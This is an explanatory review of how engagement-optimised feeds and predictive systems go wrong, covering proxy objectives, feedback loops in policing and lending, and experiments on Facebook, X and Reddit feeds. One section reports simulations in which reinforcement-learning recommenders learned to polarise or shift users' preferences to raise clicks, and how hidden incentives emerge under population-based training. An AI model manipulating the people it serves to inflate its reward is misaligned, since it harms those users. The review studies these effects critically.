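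Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world by a set of attributes that people value. Total utility rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, so once they are fully used, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The designer gives the system a fixed proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system maximizes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that total utility eventually falls below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have enough room to fall.

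Their example has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The company puts only the first two into its proxy. To see the pattern in numbers, start with a chronological feed at (1, 1, 7, 7), where total utility is 16, and let the system trade the last two attributes evenly for the first two:

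| State | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first everyone gains, because the chronological feed gave little weight to revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising while total utility falls, ending below where it began. The loss stops there in this version because no attribute can fall below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require attributes that can keep getting worse.

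Facebook's delivery of job and housing advertisements is a real case of an objective that left out an attribute, in this case equal access to the advertisements. Liu and Dean cite 2019 research which found that the platform delivered these advertisements unevenly by race and gender. This was partly because Facebook's relevance predictions favoured the people most likely to click.

The theorem describes what happens "eventually", which may be a long way off for a real feed. It also assumes a fixed proxy, whereas companies revise their feeds' weights all the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if designers keep switching the proxy to whatever people currently care about most, each step is an improvement, as long as the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too fast between revisions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among works that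 propose limiting how hard a system optimises.

Facebook revised its proxy in this way in 2018, and by its own internal account the change made matters worse. Revision helps only if whoever chooses the new proxy knows what people care about most at that moment and wants to serve it.

### What regulators and courts have found

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their model applies to design features such as autoplay. A video that starts by itself removes a moment at which the considered self might have stopped. European regulators have reasoned similarly. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Commission found that endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode".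 TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

In July, the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications, as reported in Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). According to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026), the findings also covered personalised recommendation algorithms, so the case includes the ranking itself. In November, the EU told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", as reported in Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

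None of this establishes what the companies knew. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to deal with systemic risks, which it defines as "actual or foreseeable negative effects", so the Commission can find a breach without showing that anyone at the company knew of the harm. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta did address the company's state of mind, but Meta has appealed.

Internal documents are better evidence of what a company knew. The reports on Facebook's 2018 change show that some people in the company knew of its effects after launch. Szymielewicz cites other internal Meta research that attributed 64% of new memberships of extremist groups to the company's recommendations. That figure doesn't indicate how many people joined such groups or how many would have found them anyway, but a company that has measured an effect like this can no longer call it unforeseen.

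### Other things to rank by

A platform can instead survey a sample of users on whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add that prediction to the score. Suppose the user in the earlier example would say yes to the calm post with probability 0.6 and to the angry one with probability 0.2. If the prediction has a weight of 2, the calm post scores 1.40 and the angry post 1.05, so the calm post now ranks first. Liu and Dean doubt that surveys can measure states such as happiness precisely enough for engineers to build on. A rough measure could still help with the narrower problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, which is distinguishing what users consume on impulse from what they value.

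As another approach, the researchers who surveyed X users built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by its owner's stated values. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein says it is not a cure-all and could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes.

Ranking by approval across divided groups, often called *bridging*, is meant to avoid such echoes. Suppose 80% of one political camp and 10% of the other approve of a post, while a second post gets 45% and 40%. If the camps are the same size, the first post has the higher average. A simple bridging rule would score each post by its lower figure, so the second post would win by 40 to 10. X uses a related idea in Community Notes, where users write corrections to misleading posts. Its builders explain in Lenny Distilled's *Transparency requires architectural sacrifice* that they look for agreement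 among people who have disagreed in the past.

Szymielewicz would rather change the defaults and give users more control, including the option to let an outside service curate their feed. But Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated that an outside service that sees only what users click on will misjudge what they want just as the platform does, even if its operators mean well.

Critics can object that these alternatives are proxies too. Survey answers come only from people who respond. People may state values they wish they had rather than those they live by. A bridging rule could hide a justified complaint from a small minority, because few people outside that minority would approve of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that a system that pursued any of these measures without limit would eventually do harm too.

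The objection is correct, but some proxies are still better than others. In the four-attribute example, total utility rose as long as the system supplied something the old feed had lacked. A feed optimised for replies for years probably lacks what surveys and bridging measure, so optimising for those should bring gains before it too starts to go wrong. The objection is stronger against a company that picks a better proxy once and never revises it.

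In some cases it may be better not to rely on a score at all. YouTube's app for children once depended on viewers to flag disturbing videos. Liu and Dean explain that this failed because young children may not recognise that a video is disturbing and may keep watching, so neither flags nor viewing time were reliable warnings. YouTube switched to creators it had approved in advance, which keeps many bad videos out of the candidate pool before ranking begins.

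## How a deployed system changes the people and data it learns from

Facebook's 2018 ranking change affected what publishers wrote, and people's reactions to the new posts became data for later rankings. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from. Unlike a badly chosen label, which does harm from the first day of use, a feedback loop can start from a trivial difference and take months to do damage. A test on old data will not reveal the loop because it begins only at deployment.

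### Patrols that find crime where they look

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers discover crime only in the places they visit, so the software's recommendations affect the records it later uses. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represented this loop with a standard urn model from probability theory.

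The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. District B therefore gains records at a rate equal to its share of the balls times its crime rate.

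Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Suppose also that the department plans 2,000 patrols at a time and divides them between A and B in proportion to the crimes found in each during the previous round.

| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 952 | 1,048 | 95 | 115 |
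| 3 | 905 | 1,095 | 90 | 120 |
| 10 | 596 | 1,404 | 60 | 154 |
| 25 | 184 | 1,816 | 18 | 200 |

If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get 52.4% of them. It gets that share in round 2, then exceeds it because its records now reflect both its slightly higher crime rate and its extra patrols, and by round 25 it gets 91%.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if two districts have different crime rates, their urn model eventually sends every patrol to the one with more crime. If the rates are equal, the final split of patrols depends on chance and the starting records. With one starting record for each district, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

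A department that started with 100 records for each district and never discarded any would typically need trillions of incidents before B got 90% of the patrols. The loop runs much faster when the software drops old records or gives them less weight, as in the table. PredPol, a commercial program that several US cities have used, gives recent crimes more weight and trains on a limited window of data.

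The researchers also ran the urn with crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round. Of the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them. When they ran PredPol's prediction model on the Oakland data, the split varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level.

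Residents also report crimes, and those records don't depend on where officers go. If reports make up half the weight, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, not far from 56.7%. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, B would get 53.6% instead of 52.4%. So the runaway result applies mainly to offences that few people report, such as drug use. But this conclusion assumes that residents of every district report crime at the same rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

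Their remedy is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to district A, the department drops 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in district B. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the right split. It works only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they make more arrests per visit in one district for the same behaviour, the remaining records will still be skewed.

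### Predictions that change their own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of these feedback loops. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of people and outcomes that results from deploying the model θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on case z, its average error in use is

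PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

An *optimal* model has the lowest PR(θ) of all possible models. A *stable* model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model.

The paper's example, adapted here to a bank, shows the difference. The bank has equal numbers of risky and safe borrowers. When everyone pays the same interest, the default rate is 0.7 for risky borrowers and 0.3 for safe ones. The model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for risky borrowers and 0.5 − θ for safe ones, and the bank uses these predictions to set interest. As a result, the true default rate becomes 0.7 + 0.2θ for risky borrowers and 0.3 − 0.2θ for safe ones.

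The first model learns from the old data and predicts that 70% of risky borrowers will default. The bank raises their interest rates, and 74% of them default. The next model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. The numbers settle at a stable point of 75%, where the predicted and actual default rates match. An auditor would find the model's predictions perfectly accurate, although the bank's pricing caused five percentage points of the defaults.

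The optimal model predicts an 83.3% chance of default for risky borrowers, but only 76.7% default. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 versus 0.188) because its exaggerated predictions push more risky borrowers into default and help more safe ones repay, which makes both groups easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, so the result may be bad for the borrowers or even the bank.

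In this example, each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable model by 80%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles down when

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, which measures how sharply error rises away from the best model, and β limits how fast the function's slope can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so repeated retraining converges to the stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together.

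When the condition fails, retraining may never settle on a stable model. For example, if an app predicts a jam on a road, drivers stay away and the road is clear. After being retrained on that result, the app predicts a clear road, so drivers take it and cause a jam. Perdomo and colleagues give a numerical example with this structure, in which the model alternates between 0 and 1.

Neural networks, which most large platforms use, don't meet the curvature condition. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, and again uses repeated retraining to look for a stable model. A more basic limitation is that D(θ) depends only on the current model, so the theory assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. But a borrower whom last year's model helped to bankrupt does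 not recover when the bank switches to a new one.

The theory also covers people who deliberately change their data, such as loan applicants who close credit lines to improve their scores. Users of recommender systems do something similar. CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* describes an experiment in which people changed what they engaged with to influence later recommendations. A Spotify user might skip a song they like to keep similar ones from filling their recommendations. A platform that treats every skip as dislike will infer the wrong preferences for such users.

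Accuracy after deployment is weak evidence that a system works well. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from them, and questions whether such predictors are valuable.

### How a recommender could gain by changing its users

A feed can get more clicks by matching a user's tastes or by changing them. Suppose a left-leaning reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. But if it also annoys the reader enough to raise their click rate on left-wing articles by two percentage points, the feed gains 0.4 expected clicks over the next 20 left-wing articles. A system that optimises only the next click will never show the right-wing article, because it doesn't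 count those later clicks, but a system that plans 20 steps ahead might.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions. The system recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. The simulation had five types of user, from strong left to strong right. It assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisan users more partisan, an assumption the paper supports by citing experiments on social media users.

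The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on. It then showed them mainly articles from the other side, before switching to articles from their own side in the second half. It recommended what centrists liked, since the simulation did not allow it to polarize them. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes recommendations that it would not have learned to make had recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

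The tampering gained little, since a crude alternative got about as many clicks by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then mostly sticking with the most successful source. Yet the learning algorithm learned to tamper every time the researchers retrained it. This makes the result more worrying in one respect, because a company could end up with a manipulative system it didn't need, but it also suggests that a company could avoid such a system without losing many clicks.

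In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender that planned ahead with one that optimised only the next interaction. Each simulated user made ten choices. The researchers used a theory from economics to make users drift towards preferences they expected to be easy to satisfy, given what the system had shown them. They also made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so that a system could get more engagement by moving people towards those preferences.

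The planning system scored 7.49 on engagement and the next-step system 5.71. But when the researchers scored the same recommendations by the users' original preferences, the planning system got −0.08 and the next-step system 1.99. The planning system had shifted its users' preferences so that they liked recommendations that originally had little or no value to them. The next-step system shifted preferences in the same direction, but less.

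Carroll and colleagues then penalised the planning system for moving users away from their original preferences, or from those they would have developed with random recommendations. Its score by original preferences rose to 6.21, but its engagement fell by about 30% to 5.28, below that of the ordinary next-step system. They describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement for revenue would probably not accept it voluntarily. The penalty could also discourage welcome changes, such as a growing interest in classical music.

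Training systems only on the next click, the easy safeguard these results suggest, may not be enough, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's score, and revealed if the training method can find that behaviour. Training on the next click is meant to keep the incentive to change users hidden, meaning present but not revealed.

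In one test, a system repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero. The best guess for both is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Ordinary training almost never found this trick. Researchers also trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, a common technique called population-based training. Large populations often learned the trick, although the scoring rule had not changed. Copies that happened to guess high had an easier task in the next round, so they tended not to be replaced. In another test, an algorithm set to ignore all future reward still behaved as if it were planning ahead in three of five runs.

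Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users return more often when the top article suits them. Population-based training, which selects among copies of the system, made it more accurate but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The researchers built some change into the simulation, so it would have happened under any training method, but the experiment showed that selection among copies can speed it up. Moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that none benefits from its own influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

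### Do real feeds make their users more predictable?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the Carroll study, made a much stronger claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that social media algorithms maximise clicks by changing people's preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than by showing people what they like. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes the passage and calls the claim bold and surprising.

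The theoretical part of Russell's claim is sound. The optimal model in the bank example reduces its error by making borrowers more predictable, and the simulated recommenders learned similar strategies without being programmed to. But their designers had made it possible to gain by changing users. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where a planning system would act on this incentive, and that it may not do so in real settings. Changing a real person's politics through a feed is slow and uncertain. A company would usually gain more from better predicting what the person already likes, and random variation in behaviour could hide any small additional gain from changing them.

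Russell's claim also depends on what a deployed system optimises. X's scoring formula, for instance, does not raise a post's score for how it might change the user. Such a feed can still change people, perhaps by showing someone more and more of a topic until they lose interest in everything else. That change would be a side effect, whereas Russell suggests that it is the algorithm's solution to its optimisation problem.

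Some platforms plan beyond the next click. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that Facebook has begun to use reinforcement learning, and Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta that improved performance in practice. Even next-click systems may not be entirely safe. A company that tests ten versions of a feed for several months and keeps the one with the most engagement is selecting among copies over a long period, much as population-based training does. A version that happens to make its users more compulsive could win for that reason. This is an inference from the Krueger experiments, which did not study how companies test their products.

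There is little direct evidence on how much deployed systems manipulate people's preferences. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of this influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, called the evidence for those popular ideas mixed and noted that almost every paper defined them differently. Field experiments on live platforms can test whether a feed affects attitudes, but even a clear effect would not show that the system had learned to cause it because it increased clicks.

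Liu and Dean compare a recommender with a car's autopilot to explain why it is hard to study how recommenders change people's tastes. Engineers can measure a car's speed and position, and they know the physics that connects both to steering. A platform has no comparable theory of how tastes change. If someone starts watching cookery videos, the feed may have changed their tastes, or they may have moved into a flat with a better kitchen.

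Russell's claim is a reasonable warning about systems that plan ahead, but there is little evidence that it describes the feeds people were using when he wrote it. To test this, a platform would have to compare a system that plans ahead with one that optimizes only for the next click, using real users, and measure those users' preferences independently of their clicks.

### Popularity rankings that amplify the most active users

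A feedback loop can also make what people read more extreme without changing anyone's preferences. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) demonstrated this with human participants.

Their model ranks ten news articles by popularity. Each article and user has one of five political positions, from extreme left to extreme right. Users arrive one at a time, click on one article and may then like or share it. A click adds 1 point to the article's popularity, and a like or share adds another η points. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing users have separate rankings, and the parameter λ controls how much these are personalised. A click by someone in one group counts 1 − λ times as much in the other groups' rankings. At λ = 0 everyone sees the same list, and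 at λ = 1 each group's list depends only on its own members' behaviour.

To find realistic values for users' behaviour, the researchers showed 432 people in the United States randomly ordered lists of articles on immigration, climate change, vaccination and gender policies. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to be clicked, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the tenth. People preferred articles that matched their own position. After clicking, about half of the participants at either extreme said they would like or share the article, compared with 30 to 40% of moderates and centrists.

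This last difference causes much of the feedback loop. At η = 100, the highest value in the study, a click by someone who likes or shares half the time adds 1 + 100 × 0.5 = 51 points on average, compared with 36 for someone who does so 35% of the time. The people at the extremes therefore have about 40% more influence on the ranking per click. Articles they favour move up the ranking, where more moderate people on the same side see and click on them more often.

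In simulations with these values, increasing either η or λ made the articles people clicked on more extreme and widened the gap between what left- and right-wing users read. Personalisation had the larger effect.

The researchers then recruited 1,534 people for a live version, in which each person's clicks changed the list for later participants. They compared a neutral ranking (λ = 0, η = 0) with one with full personalisation and the maximum reward (λ = 1, η = 100). Under the second ranking, left- and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, and 15 to 20% less often on centrist news. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. The clicked articles became more extreme on all four topics, although the increase for climate change was not statistically significant. The gap between left and right grew on every topic except gender.

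The experiment shows that the two features together can have this effect, but only the simulations separate their effects. A reward of 100 is also very large, since one like then counts as much as a hundred extra clicks. Each ranking had only three independent runs per topic, too few for a statistical test that treats each run as a single observation. The results held when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, which partly addresses this concern. Participants also had to choose exactly one article from each list, whereas people on a real platform can scroll past all of them.

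D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people read, not whether their opinions changed. Each participant saw only one list per topic, so the ranking could not change anyone's tastes over repeated visits. The ranking still led people to read more extreme news, because it passed the choices of the most active people on to everyone else. So if a real platform's users read more extreme news over time, that alone is not evidence for Russell's mechanism.

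The study's first experiment also casts some doubt on Russell's premise that people with extreme views are easier to predict. Centrists picked centrist articles about twice as often as chance, while people at the extremes picked articles of exactly their own position about one and a half times as often as chance. People at the extremes may be more predictable in other ways, such as in which side they choose. But by this measure, a system that profited from predictable users would have benefited from moving these participants towards the centre.

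## What experiments on social media feeds have found

D'Ignazi and colleagues tested news rankings they built themselves. Other researchers have recorded or altered the feeds people use every day on Facebook, Instagram, X, Reddit and Bluesky. Their results mostly agree on what engagement ranking shows people but conflict on whether it changes political attitudes, partly because the experiments changed different things.

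### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's ranking over two weeks in February 2023, before the platform became X. They recruited 806 American users, who each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed. At the same time, the researchers requested from Twitter's servers the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in both lists, so comparing the lists shows what the ranking adds to the user's own choice of accounts.

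The results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely values spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, a rise of 0.24 SD moves a value from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Twitter's ranking raised the partisanship of the tweets users saw by 0.24 SD, and the tweets' hostility towards the reader's political opponents by the same amount. It raised the anger expressed in tweets by 0.47 SD, and by 0.75 SD among political tweets. After reading the algorithm's selection, users felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

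Readers of the ranked feed felt more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness (0.12 SD) and anger (0.27 SD). The researchers had predicted that the ranking would make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their feeds bring users back.

Overall, users wanted to see the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but they wanted to see the political tweets it chose less (−0.18 SD). This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between what people consume on impulse and what they value, though mainly for politics.

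Milli and colleagues then re-sorted about twenty tweets for each user by whether the user wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry and hostile than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents, but such a small pool, half of it chosen for engagement, probably contained few.

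*Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes a laboratory-style experiment that suggests another way people's ratings can mislead. One thousand Americans gave their opinions on six topics, read three short posts on each, and answered again. Those who saw posts popular with their own political side ended up with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than those who saw any other ranking, but they rated the posts as more insightful.

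The Twitter audit measured reactions to single tweets during a survey. To find out whether such reactions add up to a lasting change, researchers have to change people's feeds and measure the effects over time.

### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents, wanted social media companies to drop engagement ranking and return to chronological feeds. Reason (2023) called this remedy "dogma" for many politicians and journalists. Academics working with Meta tested chronological feeds during the 2020 US election.

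In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the two platforms and, according to Fortune (2023), more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw fewer slurs and uncivil posts and more content from moderate friends.

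None of this significantly changed their political knowledge, their positions on issues or their *affective polarization*, the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other. Researchers usually measure this gap with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). However, the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content and less incivility, which might have pushed attitudes in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

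In a second experiment from the same project, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) moved down all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. Among 23,377 users, this cut the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% for three months. Users also saw somewhat less incivility and misinformation. But eight measures of attitudes that the team had specified in advance, including affective polarization, showed no detectable change. The team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them.

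The researchers suggest that politics is too small a part of Facebook for such a change to matter. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw. A typical participant saw 267 posts a day, which would include about 18 political ones, perhaps 10 of them from like-minded sources. On these rough figures, the experiment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day. The change also led participants to engage more often with the like-minded posts they still saw.

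### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Both experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In that period Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud after the November election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that these changes distorted the comparison between feeds. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, but the algorithm they tested was stricter than usual.

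Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the algorithmic feed 59. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, still fewer than the chronological feed, but with a gap roughly half as large. This calculation is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and cover slightly different periods. A surge of election misinformation may also have affected the estimate.

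The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also affects how to interpret the results on attitudes. Nyhan's team estimated those effects from surveys taken after the election, when both groups may have had calmer feeds than usual. Reducing like-minded content might have changed attitudes more at another time.

Researchers and Meta also disagreed about disclosure. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta replied that it had been forthcoming. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the academics registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms, so a company could improve its feed while it knows researchers are studying it.

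### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta team turned the algorithm off for people who already had it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, without X's cooperation. In 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

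The table shows the effect of switching, in percentage points, compared with users who stayed on the feed they had before.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
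| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The estimates in the first column are imprecise because relatively few people started on the chronological feed. The true effect on views of Zelensky could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 13 points. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the change. Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change in either direction.

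The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. X's algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. Some users discovered conservative activists this way and followed them, so those activists' posts still appear if the users return to the chronological feed. Among participants whose feeds the team could record, those who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not.

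A long-time user of an algorithmic feed has had years to follow the accounts it recommends. Switching the algorithm off stops the ranking, but the user still follows those accounts. If Facebook works in the same way, Meta's experiments could have found no effect even though the algorithm had influenced users in earlier years. This explanation also fits a 2018 experiment in which people became less polarized after deactivating Facebook, which cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as the ranking.

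The evidence for this mechanism is thin. The team had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the users who started on the chronological feed, so the rise of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about ten people. Attitudes could also persist without newly followed accounts, since someone who has changed their mind may not change it back within seven weeks. And people who had chosen a chronological feed may react differently to the algorithm from those who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but acknowledge that unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control, could matter.

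The difference between the platforms may matter just as much. About half of the posts in the X study were political, compared with about 7% on Facebook, so X's algorithm had far more political posts to rank. An experiment that switched the algorithm *on* for Facebook users would help separate these explanations.

X's conservative tilt may be an unintended consequence. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the ranking promotes whatever is engaging, which happened to be conservative at the time. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. But Gauthier and colleagues also expect an owner's preferences to influence a feed, and their experiment can't show why X's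 algorithm promoted the content it did.

### Changing what the ranking rewards

Replacing engagement ranking with a chronological feed removes useful filtering along with harmful filtering. Other experiments have kept a ranking algorithm but changed what it promotes.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, describes an experiment on X that *Science* published in 2025. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For ten days it moved these posts down in some users' feeds and up in others'. Participants knew their feeds would change but not in which direction. Moving the posts down narrowed the gap on the feeling thermometer by 2.1 points out of 100. According to The Decoder, people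 with less hostile feeds also spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

This result is harder to reconcile with Gauthier's, because a targeted change to X's algorithm affected affective polarization even though the algorithm itself did not. One possible reason is that X's two feeds differ in many ways, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts that seemed most likely to cause hostility.

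The largest test of alternative rankings is the one in Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what 9,386 adults saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The team chose two of the rankings and selected the other three through a competition among researchers:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
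- Another did the same but also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The thermometer gap shrank by about 1.5 points because people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term trend in the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the effect reverses the equivalent of two and a half years of growth. Generalised trust in other people also rose slightly. Support for partisan violence, empathy for the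 other side and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

A fall of 0.027 SD moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The result is also statistically fragile. It passed the usual 5% threshold, but the team had planned to test ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing. Reassuringly, the estimates for all five rankings showed less polarization, and Piccardi and colleagues found something similar, though only two of the five were significant on their own: the one that added news (−0.044 SD) and the one that also moved hostile content down (−0.042 SD).

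The effect on time spent differed by platform. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. This suggests that a less divisive feed doesn't have to reduce the time people spend on a platform, although the researchers don't know why X was different.

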